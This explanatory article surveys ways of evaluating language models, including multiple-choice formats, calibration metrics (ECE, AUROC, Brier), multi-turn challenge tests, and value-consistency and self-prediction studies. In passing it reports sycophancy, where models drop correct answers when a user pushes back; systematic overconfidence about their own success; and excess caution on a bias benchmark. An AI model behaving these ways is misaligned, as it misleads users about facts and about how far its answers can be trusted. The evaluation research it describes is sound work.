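# Multiple-Choice Tests, Confidence Questions and Multi-Turn Dialogues as Evaluations of Language Models

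## Three ways to question a language model, and how the answers are scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that build the models, outside researchers and public bodies evaluate them to learn what they can do and how far people can rely on their answers. An evaluator can give the model a multiple-choice question, ask it how likely its answer is to be right, or carry on a conversation with it. The same model can look well informed under one method and unreliable under another, so a claim about a model means little unless the reader knows which method was used to test it.

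In a single-turn multiple-choice test, the model gets one question with listed options and replies once, and the evaluator scores whether it chose the right option. Confidence elicitation means obtaining a number or phrase for how likely the model is to be right. A multi-turn dialogue is an exchange of several messages in which each reply depends on what came before. The factual question "Which city is the capital of Australia?" is enough to show how much these methods differ.

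### One question, asked three ways

In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator lists Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth as options A to D and asks for a letter. The model scores 1 if it outputs C and 0 otherwise, and its average over many questions is its accuracy. Scoring is easy and leaves little room for dispute, but a 1 may come from knowledge, from ruling out the other cities, or from luck, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. The score also doesn't show what the model would have written in reply to an open-ended question. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, citing Kalai and colleagues, 2025), so guessing never lowers a model's score.

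An evaluator with access to the model's internal numbers can record more than the letter. Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it puts 0.83 on "C", that token probability can serve as a measure of confidence. For an answer of several tokens, researchers commonly take the geometric mean of the probabilities, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, do:

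$$c_s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of about 0.88. This score is based on the probability of a specific wording, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" can score differently even though they are the same answer.

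Confidence elicitation replaces or supplements the letter with a number that the model states, its verbal confidence. The evaluator can ask for it at two moments. In-advance confidence is the model's estimate that it will succeed, given before it answers; after-answer confidence is its estimate that an answer it has already given is correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as different conditional probabilities:

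$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

where $c=1$ means a correct answer, $z$ is the model's written reasoning and $\hat{y}$ is the answer it settled on. Suppose the model, asked about Australia ten times, answers Canberra eight times and Sydney twice. The ideal in-advance figure is then 80%, whichever answer comes next. The ideal after-answer figure is 100% when the model has written Canberra and 0% when it has written Sydney.

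To score a stated probability, an evaluator also needs to know whether the model gets the question right. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore used two separate prompts for each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, one for the estimate and one for the attempt. Even with both results, it is unclear what the stated probability reflects. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that verbal confidence depends both on whether a model has usable information about its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that information into words accurately. Verbal confidence also changes with the phrasing of the request.

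For the dialogue, the evaluator asks the question without options. The model answers Canberra, and the user replies that this seems wrong and that the capital is surely Sydney. The evaluator records the answer before the challenge and the answer after it, so each question ends in one of four ways: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) condenses these outcomes into a formula for the change in accuracy,

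$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

in which $a$ is accuracy before the challenge, $k$ is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and $c$ is now the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Take 100 questions of which the model first gets 80 right. If it abandons a fifth of those and corrects half of the other 20, it loses 16 and gains 10, and accuracy falls to 74%. An evaluator who reported only the 74% would miss 26 reversals.

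The formula also implies that a challenge raises accuracy only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, so a model that already does well has more correct answers to lose. In *Room to Reconsider*, OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, started at 76.6% on a set of science questions, just above its break-even point of 74.2%. It lost an estimated 1.2 points, though the interval included a gain. Qwen3-4B, another small model, started at 85.9%, below its break-even point of 93.2%, so it gained.

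The before-and-after record doesn't show why the answer changed. A switch from Canberra to Sydney may be sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement), or it may show that the first answer was a guess. Token probabilities from the first turn can help an evaluator distinguish these cases, which is one argument for combining the methods.

Free-form replies are also harder to mark automatically, because a program cannot score "Canberra, although many people think of Sydney" by comparing letters. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies. Judges make errors too, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a judge with misleading confidence biases the rankings and reported improvements that depend on it.

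The doubting user is also often simulated, meaning that a language model plays the user in the test conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave this role to GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. It had the full description of a task and revealed it piece by piece, choosing and rewording each piece to fit the conversation. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or the other automatic components in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. These low rates are good evidence that the simulator followed its instructions, but they don't show that people talk this way, and Laban and Hayashi write that their simulated conversations do not represent those between humans and AI.

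### Scoring a stated probability

Marking a letter takes no theory. Marking "60%" does, because no single answer can prove the figure wrong. Canberra may be right and 60% may still have been a fair estimate, in the way that a dry day does not refute a 40% chance of rain. Evaluators therefore pool many questions and look for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Perfect calibration means that, for every value $p$,

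$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. They describe their review as an illustration, and it may have missed isolated cases.

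The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0, the best possible score. But its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case.

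Wide bins can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose half of a model's answers carry 62% confidence and are right 72% of the time, while the other half carry 68% confidence and are right 58% of the time. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Narrower bins that separate the two groups give an ECE of 0.10.

What the constant model lacks is discrimination, and the standard measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Draw one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one received the higher confidence $s$. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the convention that a tie earns half credit, which gives

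$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every pair is a tie for the constant model, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

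$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant model is off by 0.4 on the 60% of answers that are right and by 0.6 on the 40% that are wrong, so its score is $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$.

Squaring the error rewards accurate statements of confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so overstating and understating confidence both raise the expected score. Brier (1950) devised the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to discourage weather forecasters from "hedging" or playing the system. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure that language-model papers report for the same forecasts.

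An overconfident model might also answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its confidence is 95% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 80% on the other 40, of which only 6 are right. Its average confidence is 89%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper group and 0.65 in the lower, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.29$, which is very poor. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 of them and ties in 528, so the AUROC is $(1836 + 264)/2400 = 0.875$. The Brier score is 0.276, slightly worse than that of the constant model.

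Yet the overconfident model is arguably more useful. Someone who keeps only its 95% answers has 60 answers, 90% of which are right, whereas the constant model's confidence numbers can't be used to choose a subset. An evaluator who has marked answers can also easily correct the overstatement by reading "95%" as 90% and "80%" as 15%. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes.

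| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| Overconfident model | 60% | 89% | 0.29 | 0.875 | 0.276 |
| Overconfident model, rescaled | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 |

A multiple-choice test scored by accuracy alone would put all three rows level. The Brier column makes sense once one splits the score into the parts that *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For groups of answers that share a stated confidence $p_k$, with accuracy $a_k$, share of all answers $w_k$ and overall accuracy $\bar{a}$,

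$$\text{BS} = \sum_k w_k(p_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k(a_k - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

The last term is 0.24 in every row. Poor calibration worsens the overconfident model's score by about 0.171, while separating strong answers from weak ones improves it by 0.135. Rescaling removes the calibration penalty and keeps the improvement.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether the stated confidences match how often the answers are correct. That is right for a user who reads "80%" on a screen. For a developer who can rescale the confidences, the example suggests that AUROC is more useful, because no rescaling can turn a constant 60% into a ranking. However, a correction fitted to one set of questions may fail on another.

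AUROC has a different weakness. How well confidence separates right from wrong answers depends partly on how good the model is at the task, which makes it awkward to compare a strong model with a weak one. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the sensitivity of a person's confidence ratings (meta-$d'$) by the person's sensitivity on the task itself ($d'$). *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes attempts to apply this ratio to language models. These typically need constrained response formats or an outside judgement of correctness, so they fit multiple-choice questions better than free conversation.

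All of these measures treat each question as a separate event. Researchers have adapted ECE for dialogues. Zhang and colleagues compute it separately at each turn, and *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a variant that checks whether confidence rises as information accumulates.

### Validity and reliability

Two ideas from educational testing, validity and reliability, apply to all the scores described so far. Validity is whether a test measures what its users claim it measures. If a model picks Canberra only because the other three options look implausible, the item is a poor measure of geographical knowledge. Reliability is whether the test gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person scores it. The result is unreliable if the model picks C today and A tomorrow, or if one judge passes a reply and another fails it.

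A test can become more reliable but less valid. *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence*, by Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff, recounts how examiners in the 1930s weighted students' answers by their stated confidence and reported more reliable scores. Later studies found that people differ in how confident they tend to be, and that their knowledge does not fully explain the differences. The weighted scores were therefore partly measuring temperament, and the practice declined. Similarly, when a language model states 95% confidence on nearly every question, the figure may partly reflect a general tendency to express high confidence rather than what the model knows.

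### Where the methods came from

Meteorologists and examiners collected confidence ratings long before language models existed. In 1906 W. E. Cooke proposed attaching a number from 1 to 5 to each weather forecast. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, reproduces the scale, on which a 4 meant that the forecaster expected to be wrong about one time in ten. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, traces parts of the reasoning to before Cooke. Brier introduced his score in 1950, and according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. In psychology, Henmon cautioned in 1911 that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy" (quoted by Koevoets-Beach and colleagues). By the time of Echternacht (1971), in *The Use of Confidence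 Testing in Objective Tests*, examiners had some forty years of scoring schemes to compare. For language models, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model judge its own answer as true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence, a method that Zhang and colleagues still use as a baseline. MT-Bench, from 2023, was an early and popular test of conversation, and its creators used crowd-sourced ratings to check how well a language model could act as judge. Laban and Hayashi class it among tests whose turns are related but can be marked separately, a group that excludes tests where a model has to piece together a request from several messages.

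## Single-turn multiple-choice tests, and what changes when the options are removed

Marking a language model's multiple-choice answer takes judgement, because the model produces both probabilities and text, and the evaluator has to decide which of these counts as the model's choice before checking it against the key.

### Two ways to read a choice

One method uses token probabilities. The evaluator supplies the question $x$ with its listed options, looks up how probable each option letter is as the next token, and takes the most probable one:

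$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(o \mid x)$$

Taking the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer always yields an answer, even from a model with no training in following instructions. But the four letters may hold very little of the total probability. If the model's most likely response starts with "The capital is", the letters might share only 2%, and the score would depend on which letter ranks highest within that 2%.

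In the other method, the model writes its reply and a program finds the letter in it. This is closer to what a user sees, and it appears to be more stable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which small changes to a question affected the scores of instruction-trained models less when evaluators used the generated text than when they used the probability of the first token.

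Mistakes in finding the answer letter can change a score greatly, even when the model stays the same. In one of Gringras's side experiments, the program looked for any single capital letter and picked up the pronoun "I" in long replies. Scores differed by 48 points between two software frameworks, one that elicited long replies and one that elicited single letters. Correcting the rule reduced the difference to 15 points. In the same study, taking the last option letter in a reply instead of the first raised the score of Llama 4, a Meta model, from 76.7% to 93.0% on a test of social bias, because Llama 4 tends to discuss the options before choosing one.

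### How the options affect the answer

The order of the options affects language models' answers, though it shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answer. Gringras cites one group that found that reordering alone changed accuracy by between 13% and 75% on a range of benchmarks. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of responses in both orders, so that a model with no bias towards either position would choose "A" half the time. All 18 model configurations with enough usable data were significantly biased, ten towards A and eight towards B. The share of A choices ranged from about 39% to about 66%. An evaluator who runs only one order can't distinguish this bias from a real preference for one of the responses.

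Listed options also reward guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 70% on four-option questions and 64% on ten-option questions. This is one reason to add options, as MMLU-Pro did when it expanded the exam benchmark MMLU from four options to ten.

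The formula assumes blind guessing, but models can do better than that. Gringras cites evidence that they often pick the least wrong option by elimination, without recognising the right one. Gringras also cites Chandak and colleagues, who found that the answer choices in many prominent benchmarks reveal a lot about which one is correct. Adding more options helps little if the wrong ones are easy to spot. Consistent with this, Myrzakhan and colleagues, also reviewed by Gringras, saw accuracy fall by about 25 points on average when they removed the options.

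### Identical questions with and without options

Most of this earlier work used tests of knowledge. Gringras extended the comparison to tests of safety, where changing the format could change whether a model is judged biased or sycophantic. The experiment used 220 items and the February 2026 versions of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered each item with and without options. In each format, it answered once through a direct call and once through a chain of calls that all contained the full question, for a total of 4,400 replies across the five models. The chain made little difference overall, so the figures below combine the two methods.

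The items came from five sources. Each BBQ item is a short passage about people from different social groups, followed by a question that the passage may or may not answer. In the sycophancy items, a user expresses an opinion and asks for the model's view. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, the factual-recall items concern how AI models work, and MMLU tests academic knowledge. Higher scores are better in every row, and the gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

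| Benchmark | Items | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The factual-recall result is not significantly different from zero, but with only ten items, its interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so format may still affect factual recall.

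The MMLU results partly match the guessing formula. With four options, a score of 85.4% corresponds to knowing about 80.5% of the answers, so blind guessing alone could account for about five points of the nine-point gap. Elimination, clues and defective questions may explain some of the rest. Three of the 50 items still referred to options the model could no longer see, and removing them reduced the gap among direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

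The gap on BBQ looks small, but failures fell from 34 in 600 replies to 5 when the options were removed. Hedging probably doesn't explain most of this drop, because 23 of the 29 avoided failures were on items whose passage contains the answer, where hedging would be wrong. More likely, showing models a "can't be determined" option leads them to choose it too often. In a separate run of 300 BBQ items, Gringras found that six models chose "unknown" on 9.4% of the questions that the passage did answer. If this explanation is right, much of what the multiple-choice version records as failure on a bias test is excess caution rather than prejudice.

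The sycophancy gap is the largest, and it varies greatly between models.

| Model | With options | Without options | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |

GPT-5.2 is the least sycophantic model when the options are present, and Opus is when they are absent. Gringras suggests that seeing the agreeable option may draw models towards it. The scoring rule may also matter, because the multiple-choice version counts any choice that matches the user's opinion as sycophantic, even one the model would have made for any user. If the users' opinions were evenly balanced, a model that ignored them would score only about 50%. An open reply can also lay out both sides, which a forced choice doesn't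 allow.

### Why the gap belongs to the whole protocol

Gringras changed both the reply format and the marking method. A program read the letter from the multiple-choice replies, while an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open ones under a separate rubric for each benchmark. A model could behave identically in both formats and still get different scores if the judge were lenient. LLM judges also have biases, for example towards longer replies. The 19.6-point difference therefore reflects the prompt, reply format and marking method together, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

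Uniform leniency by the judge would not explain why results go up on BBQ and down on MMLU, but each benchmark had its own rubric, so the leniency might have varied too. Gringras had an Opus 4.6 agent audit 30 open BBQ replies, and it found no lenient marks. GPT-5.2 rescored another 200 replies and agreed with the original label on 179 of the 198 that could be compared, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.79 overall and above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but only 0.49 on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. However, these 200 replies came from the main study, where a program had read most of the answers as letters, so they don't test the judge's marks on the open-ended items. Marking by people who don't know which model wrote a reply would be a better check, as Gringras acknowledges, but nobody has done it for these data.

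The main study partly gets around the problem. Gringras collected 60,112 scored replies from six models on four safety benchmarks to test whether scores change when developers wrap a model in a scaffold, software that makes several calls to the model and combines the results. Two scaffolds lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call, and merges the replies. The splitting step usually drops the answer options, so the model does most of the work without them, although it gets them back in the final call, where it picks a letter.

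Gringras then put the options back into every call for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The same program read the final letter in every condition, so a lenient judge can't explain the recovery. This recovery is the study's best evidence that the options themselves affect the answers, although the restored version also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction may have contributed.

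The marking method can also produce false findings. For the refusal test, Gringras first used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Its labels agreed poorly with those of the LLM judge (kappa 0.35), and relying on it would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek showed a 14.2-point decline when marked by the program but a 3.6-point rise when marked by the LLM judge.

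Another limitation is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, built most of the evaluation software. Small choices about prompts or how to read answers could favour it. All models ran through the same code, and the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without Opus. In the format experiment, leaving Opus out reduces the sycophancy gap from 19.6 to about 16 points. The sycophancy items also came from an earlier Claude model. An independent replication with software built by a different model would test for any such bias better than excluding Opus does.

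### Can one number summarise the scores?

Developers and regulators may want to average such scores into a single safety figure. Gringras estimated how reliable that figure would be with a generalizability coefficient, $G$. It is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, as opposed to the particular benchmarks and set-ups in the test. When every model takes every benchmark in every set-up, the standard form is

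$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{n_s n_b}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{ms}$ and $\sigma^2_{mb}$ measure how much the models' relative standing shifts between set-ups and between benchmarks, and $\sigma^2_{msb}$ is the remaining variance. The study had four set-ups ($n_s$) and four benchmarks ($n_b$). A value of 1 would mean that a different selection of tests would reproduce the models' relative standing, and a value of 0 would mean that their standing on one selection would not help predict their standing on another.

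The estimate of $G$ was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models are too few to distinguish a useless average from a very good one. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, but the interval still starts at zero. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks, so adding benchmarks should help, but Gringras projects only 0.51 even with twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups. A low $G$ means that averaging a bias score with a sycophancy score may not produce a stable property of the model, although each test may still be repeatable on its own. The interval is too wide to prove that the average is unstable, but its width does rule out using the average to decide whether to release a model.

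### Ratings, choices and free answers about values

Unlike MMLU questions, questions about values have no answer key, so researchers check whether a model's answers agree with one another. Much of this work uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which include security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction.

Chetvergov and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of formats, using 5,144 situations from four existing collections and 35 configurations of mostly small and medium-sized open models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote a free answer without seeing the options. GLM-4.7's answers to one situation differed sharply between formats. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons,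 and its free answer discussed legal options, safety and regaining control.

Ratings generally predicted choices. The researchers gave a model 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the one it had rated lower and 0.5 when the ratings were tied, so an average of 0.5 means no relation. Of the 35 configurations, 17 produced enough readable output for an estimate, and their median was 0.73. The relation was positive for all 17 in all four collections, but only ten met all of the researchers' criteria for coverage, statistical significance and consistency. The evidence for the other seven was insufficient.

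Ratings seem to match free answers less closely than they match choices. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten values by how strongly each model expressed them in each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices but 0.43 between ratings and free answers. However, automatic scorers disagree about which values a free answer expresses. One found no value in almost half the answers, while another found several in nearly every one. Human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. No configuration had enough scorable text to meet the researchers' requirements, so the lower correlation may be due as much to the scorers as to the models.

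When a model later had to choose between its own free answer and one written by someone else, it strongly preferred its own, with a median preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1 among the 17 configurations that qualified. The free answers are therefore related to later choices. But a model may prefer its own text for its style or completeness, so this doesn't establish that the values match.

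*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and people's answers to a standard questionnaire with their choices in realistic situations. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and 47 Americans who passed the attention checks first completed a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. They then chose among actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit posts that sought advice, with each action written to express a different value. Questionnaire answers and choices correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation compares just ten pairs of numbers, one per value, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.41 is weak evidence of a real difference between models and people.

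The researchers call this a gap between knowing and acting. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause, since four of the models could pick the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time. The cause may instead be the options, which were all written by GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5. An action written to express hedonism may be poor advice for someone in debt. All ten models made almost identical choices, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair. The average of the human choices also correlated with theirs at 0.99, though individual people differed widely. We would expect such close agreement if some options were plainly more sensible than others. In that case, the choices would reflect good sense about Reddit problems more than any ranking of values.

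Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, for 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, how closely the two rankings matched varied greatly between models. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and left those replies out of the ranking. The rankings matched much more closely; for Llama 3.1 405B the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained.

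The same models can thus look consistent or inconsistent depending on whether "depends" is offered as an option, and in which list of options. If weak preferences add noise, discarding them would strengthen the correlation, which could explain the improvement. But a user who presents a real dilemma may not accept "it depends", so the 0.7 isn't necessarily the true figure or the 0.2 an error.

### A fault of the test or a fact about the model

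Some inconsistency is clearly a fault of the test. When a program mistakes "I" for an answer, the resulting inconsistency isn't evidence about the model. A lean towards position A is a property of the model, but not the one a bias or values test is supposed to measure. An evaluator can detect it by reversing the order of the options.

Keeping the test fixed and changing the model can show whether some of the inconsistency across formats comes from the model. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice knowledge questions as true/false, fill-in and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each, and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two wordings right. GLM4-9B, a small model, solved 12.08% of the test items in all four formats before this training and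 19.61% after training on other items in all four formats. A comparable amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone mostly improved multiple-choice scores and left consistency about the same. Because the test questions had not changed, at least part of the original inconsistency must have come from the model.

It is harder to say how large a part. Liu and colleagues divide the share of items solved in all formats by the share solved in at least one, and luck inflates the second figure. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a model that knew nothing and guessed independently each time would solve half the true/false items, about 16% of the four-option items, and about 58% of items in at least one format. Some apparent failures to transfer knowledge are therefore lucky guesses that didn't repeat. The rewriting also introduced errors. Human checkers judged that about 8% of the rewrites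 they sampled had not preserved the intended answer.

A forced choice between values presupposes a preference. If a model has none, the test will still produce a ranking, shaped by incidental details of wording or order. The inconsistency is then a fault of the test, even though the model really does lack a settled preference. Mahajan and colleagues found that when models had a neutral option, between 48% and 100% of their answers to the abstract questions were neutral, which suggests that they often lack settled preferences. But models may also answer "depends" out of caution learned in training. The results of Chetvergov and colleagues give this explanation some support, because without a neutral option, ratings predicted choices in every collection, including the one that supplied Mahajan's dilemmas. The two studies tested different models, so this is only suggestive, but it does indicate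 that a neutral reply can hide a preference that a forced choice would reveal.

When Huang and colleagues repeated five dilemmas with the options in a different order, their human participants gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. Some instability in answers about values is normal, and a test that treats every reversal by a model as a defect holds it to a standard that people don't meet.

### The case for multiple choice

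Despite these distortions, multiple choice has two advantages that no open format matches: once the extraction rule works, the marking is exact, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result. In Gringras's main study, a program could mark 80.7% of the replies without an LLM judge, and the findings that depended on the marking method came from the rest. The clearest results in *STONIC* also come from ratings and choices, while the value profiles drawn from free text covered too few answers to meet the study's requirements.

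Multiple-choice questions are easy to repeat because a reply can be a single letter. Chetvergov and colleagues planned 978,040 requests for their main comparison, including every pair in both orders. Huang and colleagues used five versions of each prompt and found that the share of choices going to each value varied by only 2.5% on average between versions, against 9.3% for the questionnaire scores. Researchers find most distortions of multiple choice through this kind of repetition. Judging as many long replies would take far more work and would add the judge's errors to the model's.

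Fixed options also allow direct comparison. Ten models and 47 people can answer the same items, and a new model can answer them a year later and be scored with the same key. Multiple choice is therefore well suited to tracking whether one version of a model knows more than the last. It is a weaker guide to what a user will read in an ordinary reply, and a single choice can't show whether the model would keep its answer in a debate, where stated opinions can shift. Gringras recommends that developers report every safety benchmark both with and without answer options, and rates the extra cost as low.

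## Asking a model whether it will succeed, before it answers

A multiple-choice score comes from answers a model has already given, but someone deciding whether to give a model a task would like an estimate of its success earlier, when declining the task would waste little effort. The model's in-advance confidence could provide that estimate. In the purest form of the method, the evaluator shows the model the task, tells it not to solve it, and asks only for its probability of success. The model then attempts the same task in a separate call that doesn't include the estimate. The model's overconfidence is its average stated probability over many tasks minus the share of those tasks it solves.

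### Predictions about a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues used this form in the first of three experiments, with 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They warned the models in the prompt that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence fell and AUROC rose with general ability, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

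The method's main weakness is with reasoning models, which write out their working, often hidden from the user, before they reply. Such a model can solve a short task in its reasoning before it states its confidence, so the evaluator would unintentionally measure confidence after the task was solved. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero. However, people often use these models with reasoning switched on, and the results may not carry over to that setting.

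Longer tasks can avoid this problem because a model can't easily finish them in its reasoning. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to configure a server, repair code or process data. The models were GLM-5.2, a large open model; Qwen3.5-9B, a small one; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model saw only the task description before giving its estimate. It also made 32 independent attempts at each task, so its estimate could be compared with a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

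| Model | Success, TBLite | Overconfidence in points | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

The columns for TBLite, the easier benchmark, add up to average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The predictions differ by at most 9 points, while the success rates differ by 31. The small models are more overconfident mainly because they solve fewer tasks but their predictions are only slightly lower. On one task about a web service with login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

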